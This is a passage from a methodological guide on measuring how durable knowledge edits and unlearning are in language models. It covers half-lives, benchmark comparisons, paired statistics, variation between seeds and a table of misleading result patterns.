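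Chang and colleagues injected the facts by ordinary training, so localized edits may fade differently. They also used the model just before the injection as their baseline, rather than an unedited copy given the same further training. In their experiments, facts presented in ten different wordings tended to fade more slowly than facts presented ten times in the same wording. The projected number of training tokens before a fact faded completely was dozens of times smaller with a batch size of 128 than with 2,048, which is another reason to report the batch size along with the curve.

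The half-life summarizes the retention curve as one number, the training step at which retention first falls to 50 per cent. If retention is 62 per cent after 256 steps and 47 per cent after 512, linear interpolation puts the crossing (62 − 50) / (62 − 47) = 0.8 of the way between them. The half-life is then 256 + 0.8 × (512 − 256), or about 461 steps.

*ForgetBench* calculates half-lives in this way but counts later edits instead of training steps. It writes up to 500 facts into each model and retests all the earlier ones after every ten edits. By half-life alone, WISE looks more durable than AlphaEdit in Llama-3-8B, at 52 edits against 39, but it succeeded on only 2 per cent of new edits, compared with 56 per cent for AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit's average accuracy over the whole curve was also about twice as high, at 7.6 per cent against 3.5.

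A half-life can also be meaningless if the test allows guessing. *ForgetBench* includes multiple-choice questions, and its published example has four options. On this part of the test, WISE started at 30 per cent in Llama-3-8B. Half of that is 15 per cent, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The edits could all be gone before accuracy got that low. Subtracting the score of an unedited copy avoids the problem.

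Some curves never fall to half within the experiment. AlphaEdit's half-life in DeepSeek-R1 was therefore "more than 500" edits. The researcher should report such a result as a lower limit and not leave it out when averaging half-lives. Other curves fall and then rise again. On the multiple-choice questions, UltraEdit had a half-life of 458 edits in Qwen2.5-7B, but accuracy was higher at the end of the curve than at the start. The end of the curve is also its least reliable part. With 500 edits and a test after every ten, the first point on the smoothed curve averages 500 answers and the last averages ten.

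The retention of a single fact is even less reliable if the edit hardly worked. Suppose one edit raises the probability of its answer by 0.80 and later training reduces that gain to 0.40, while another edit raises the probability of its answer by 0.01 and later training happens to increase that gain to 0.03. The retentions are 50 and 300 per cent, which average 175 per cent. Dividing the total remaining effect by the total immediate effect gives 0.43 / 0.81, or 53 per cent, which is much more sensible. Chang and colleagues removed outliers to deal with this problem, but using totals avoids having to decide which facts to remove.

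### Uncertainty over facts and training runs

After training, the located edit in the invented example beats the random one by 5 points. The best way to judge whether this could be chance is to compare the two edits fact by fact, since some facts are harder than others for both. Suppose both edits succeed on 450 facts and both fail on 400. The located edit alone succeeds on 100, and the random edit alone succeeds on 50. The standard error of the difference is

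√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

where b and c are the numbers of facts on which only one edit succeeds, and n is the total. With b = 100, c = 50 and n = 1,000, it is 1.2 points, so the lead of 5 points is about four standard errors. If the researcher ignored the pairing and treated the arms as separate samples, the standard error would be 2.2 points.

A bootstrap is easier for corrected retention, which combines four scores. The researcher draws 1,000 facts at random, allowing repeats, and keeps each fact's results from all the arms together. The researcher then calculates corrected retention for several thousand such draws, and the confidence interval spans the middle 95 per cent of the values.

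Both methods account only for the choice of facts. The result might also change if the same edited model were fine-tuned again with a different random seed, which changes such things as the order of the data. To measure that variation, the researcher has to repeat the training, using the same seed for every arm within a run so that the arms can be compared. Suppose the located edit leads by 11, −1, 5, 8 and 2 points in five runs. The average lead is still 5 points, but the 95 per cent interval is now about −1 to 11. Because that interval includes zero, a lead that looked certain after one run with 1,000 facts is no longer clear. Testing more facts in that run wouldn't have revealed the problem.

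*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* paired its runs this way, training the SimNPO unlearning method with and without an extra term on three seeds. The term lowered average recovery in every run, by 0.101 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a spread of 0.032. If that spread is the standard deviation between seeds, the 95 per cent interval runs from a reduction of about 0.02 to one of about 0.18. The results suggest that the term helps, but three seeds are too few to show by how much.

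Results also vary between random locations, so each run should use a new random choice of components. Some choices may do well by luck, as 5 of Wang and Veitch's 24 random heads did. The located edit would outlast all of 19 random ones by chance only 1 time in 20. Every random choice needs its own fine-tuning run, so this part of the experiment takes the most compute.

The facts in one batch of edits aren't fully independent, because the edits change the same weights and can interfere with each other. Cheng and colleagues suggest that such interference explains why some edits fail at first and succeed after fine-tuning. Using a different set of facts in each run would show whether the result depends on a particular batch. Running the experiment five times requires 15 fine-tuning runs, because three of its five arms include later training.

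### False alarms and signs of an illusion

A change in answer format can look like a lost edit. Cheng and colleagues' main experiments used mostly multiple-choice questions for fine-tuning. A model trained on such data might answer "Option 2" when asked for an actress's mother tongue, or write "The correct answer is English" where the test expects only "English". A strict test would count both as failures, even if the edit still worked. The researcher can read a sample of the answers, compare the probabilities of the old and new answers, and check whether the train-only model shows the same format changes on unedited facts.

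An edit can also fail without the old answer coming back. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, an edit changed Laurent Cars's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning the model answered "London". Counting new, old and other answers separately helps because a rise in old answers suggests the original fact has returned, while a rise in other answers may mean general damage or a change of format.

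If the model chooses its words at random, some edits will appear to flip even without further training. Testing the edit-only model twice shows how many. General damage to the model can also make an edit seem more durable than it is, as with the unlearned models that regained little in Ataee and Triantafillou's relearning test because they had largely stopped working.

The table lists patterns a researcher should look for. The first seven are signs that the evidence for an edit, its durability or its location is weaker than it appears from the scores. The last four may be false alarms.

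| Pattern | What it implies |
|---|---|
| The edited model's success falls to the train-only level | The edit no longer makes a measurable difference, even if the score is well above zero |
| The edited model stays high, but the train-only model rises to the same level | Later training taught the new answers, so the result doesn't show that the edit lasted |
| Located and random edits do equally well before and after training | The location earns no credit, even if both edits last |
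| The located edit starts ahead and keeps the same lead | The location may help the edit work, but there is no sign that it slows the loss |
| The average hardly changes, but many edits flip in both directions | Individual edits are unstable, and new successes conceal the losses |
| Success lasts on the original prompts but not on rewordings | The model has kept a response to one wording, not a usable fact |
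| An unlearned model regains nothing, but also fails at other tasks | The model is damaged, so the test can't show that the unlearning is durable |
| Free answers fail, but the new answer is still more probable than the old one | The answer format may have changed while the edit survived |
| Edited facts and unedited known facts fall by similar amounts | The training probably caused general damage or changed the format, and did not single out the edit |
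| Edits flip about as often when the researcher tests the same model twice | Random variation in the answers explains the apparent losses |
| The loss appears in one training run but not in the others | The result may depend on the seed, so the experiment needs more runs |
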